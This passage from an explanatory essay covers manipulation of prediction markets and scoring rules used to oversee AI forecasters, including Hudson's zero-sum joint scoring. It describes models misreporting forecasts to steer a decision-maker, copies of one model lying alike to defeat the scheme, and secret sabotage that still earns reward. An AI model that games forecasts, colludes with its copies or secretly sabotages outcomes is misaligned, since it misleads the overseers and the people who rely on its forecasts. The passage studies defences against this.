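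The argument works only if other traders suspect that a price movement may carry no information, can find out the truth for less than they would gain, and have the funds to act. In the example, the correcting trader has to risk 33.6 to earn an average of 8.7. Traders who treat the price as evidence will not correct the manipulated price, and neither will copies of one model that share the manipulator's false belief.

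Rasooly and Rozzi simulated this last step of the argument in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). In their basic simulation, eleven traders with different beliefs undid only about 40% of a push in the price from 0.5 to 0.55. When traders fully adopted the market price as their own belief, they undid none of it.

Rasooly and Rozzi then ran a field experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet a currency they could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, betting to raise the price by five percentage points in the first and lower it by five in the second, and leaving the third alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Automated traders looking for mispriced contracts already made a large share of the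 trades on the site.

Prices recovered faster where traders had other information or where there were more traders. In the first week, traders undid 47% of the push on questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23% on the others, though this difference is only marginally significant. They undid 33% in markets with an above-average number of traders and 17% in the rest.

The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, because traders had little reason to correct the price. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where a five-point push would have cost more than about $2. In a market correctly priced at 0.5, a trader who undid such a push would have earned roughly ten cents on average. The pushes were also small enough to look plausible, and nobody pushed again when the price recovered.

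In a follow-up between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi used contracts that traders could redeem for real dollars. They moved the prices of 110 markets by four points, spending an average of $15.72 on each. Other traders again pushed prices part of the way back, but over the following days the average price stayed higher in the markets Rasooly and Rozzi had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. They tracked these markets for only about a week, until Manifold abruptly closed most of them. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) also presents laboratory evidence against the view that prediction markets withstand manipulation.

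When a sponsor uses market prices to oversee AI systems, Hanson's argument should therefore hold best for questions with large subsidies and many independent traders, and worst for obscure questions that few traders know anything about.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who can't affect the event maximizes her expected score by reporting honestly, but she may still prefer some events to others. Under the logarithmic rule with $b = 1$, an honest forecaster of a fair coin expects a score of log 0.5, or −0.69. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, she expects −0.33, so she would gain by swapping the fair coin for the biased one.

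Forecasters can often change the outcome because people act on forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Without extra care 90% of them die, and with it 20% do. A forecaster who predicts more than 70% triggers the care and is badly wrong. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care, so 90% of the patients die.

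Asking for a separate forecast of each option doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a city wants crime to fall, and the chance of this is 0.5 with better street lighting and 0.25 with a curfew. If a forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the city chooses lighting and she expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If she lowers her forecast for lighting to 0.2, the city chooses the curfew and she expects −0.56. Nobody catches the lie, because the city never tries lighting. Othman and Sandholm, whose example this adapts, proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with one forecaster if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best.

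Training on historical data doesn't directly reward a model for influencing outcomes. Hudson lists ways this behavior could still arise, for example if a model searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, or if developers keep whichever models score best in use.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each one the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. With $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ receives

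$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is its ordinary score for the option actually chosen. The payments add up to zero. If an option makes the outcome easier to predict, every forecaster's score rises by the same amount and nobody gains.

The decision-maker also needs a suitable rule for choosing. Under one that Hudson analyses, the city takes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option with the best one. Ada and Ben both know the true chances:

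| Forecasts | City chooses | Ada's payment | Ben's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Lighting | 0 | 0 |
| Ada says 0.2 for lighting, Ben is honest | Lighting | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Ada says 0.9 for the curfew, Ben is honest | Curfew | −1.19 | 1.19 |
| Both say 0.2 for lighting | Curfew | 0 | 0 |

Hudson proves that the city chooses the best option in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this. The last row isn't an equilibrium, because Ben could earn 0.22 by telling the truth. But if the forecasters were copies of one model that always answered alike, one would never tell the truth while the other lied, and they would lose nothing by lying. Hudson's training method partly deals with this by comparing a model with a frozen copy of itself, so each update treats the other forecaster's answers as fixed.

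Hudson trained models in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes, under conditions that rewarded influence over the decision. With an ordinary score, the models became more accurate about the chosen option but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept improving. The zero-sum score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Comparing two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this manipulation better than only ending the reward for influence.

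The guarantee rewards honesty only about the option that the decision-maker takes, so forecasts about rejected options can still be wrong. Choosing at random among acceptable options extends the guarantee to all of them, but the decision-maker will sometimes take a worse one. The options must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still influence what he orders. Detailed options can make for a long list, but Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search it by repeatedly halving it, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

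The proofs also assume that all the forecasters have the same information, which matters most when an agent can influence the events it forecasts. If Ada openly makes an event certain, Ben also forecasts it correctly and she gains nothing. If she does it secretly while Ben still forecasts 0.5, she earns 0.69 at his expense. Scoring forecasters against each other therefore removes the reward for influence that every forecaster can see, but still rewards secret sabotage.
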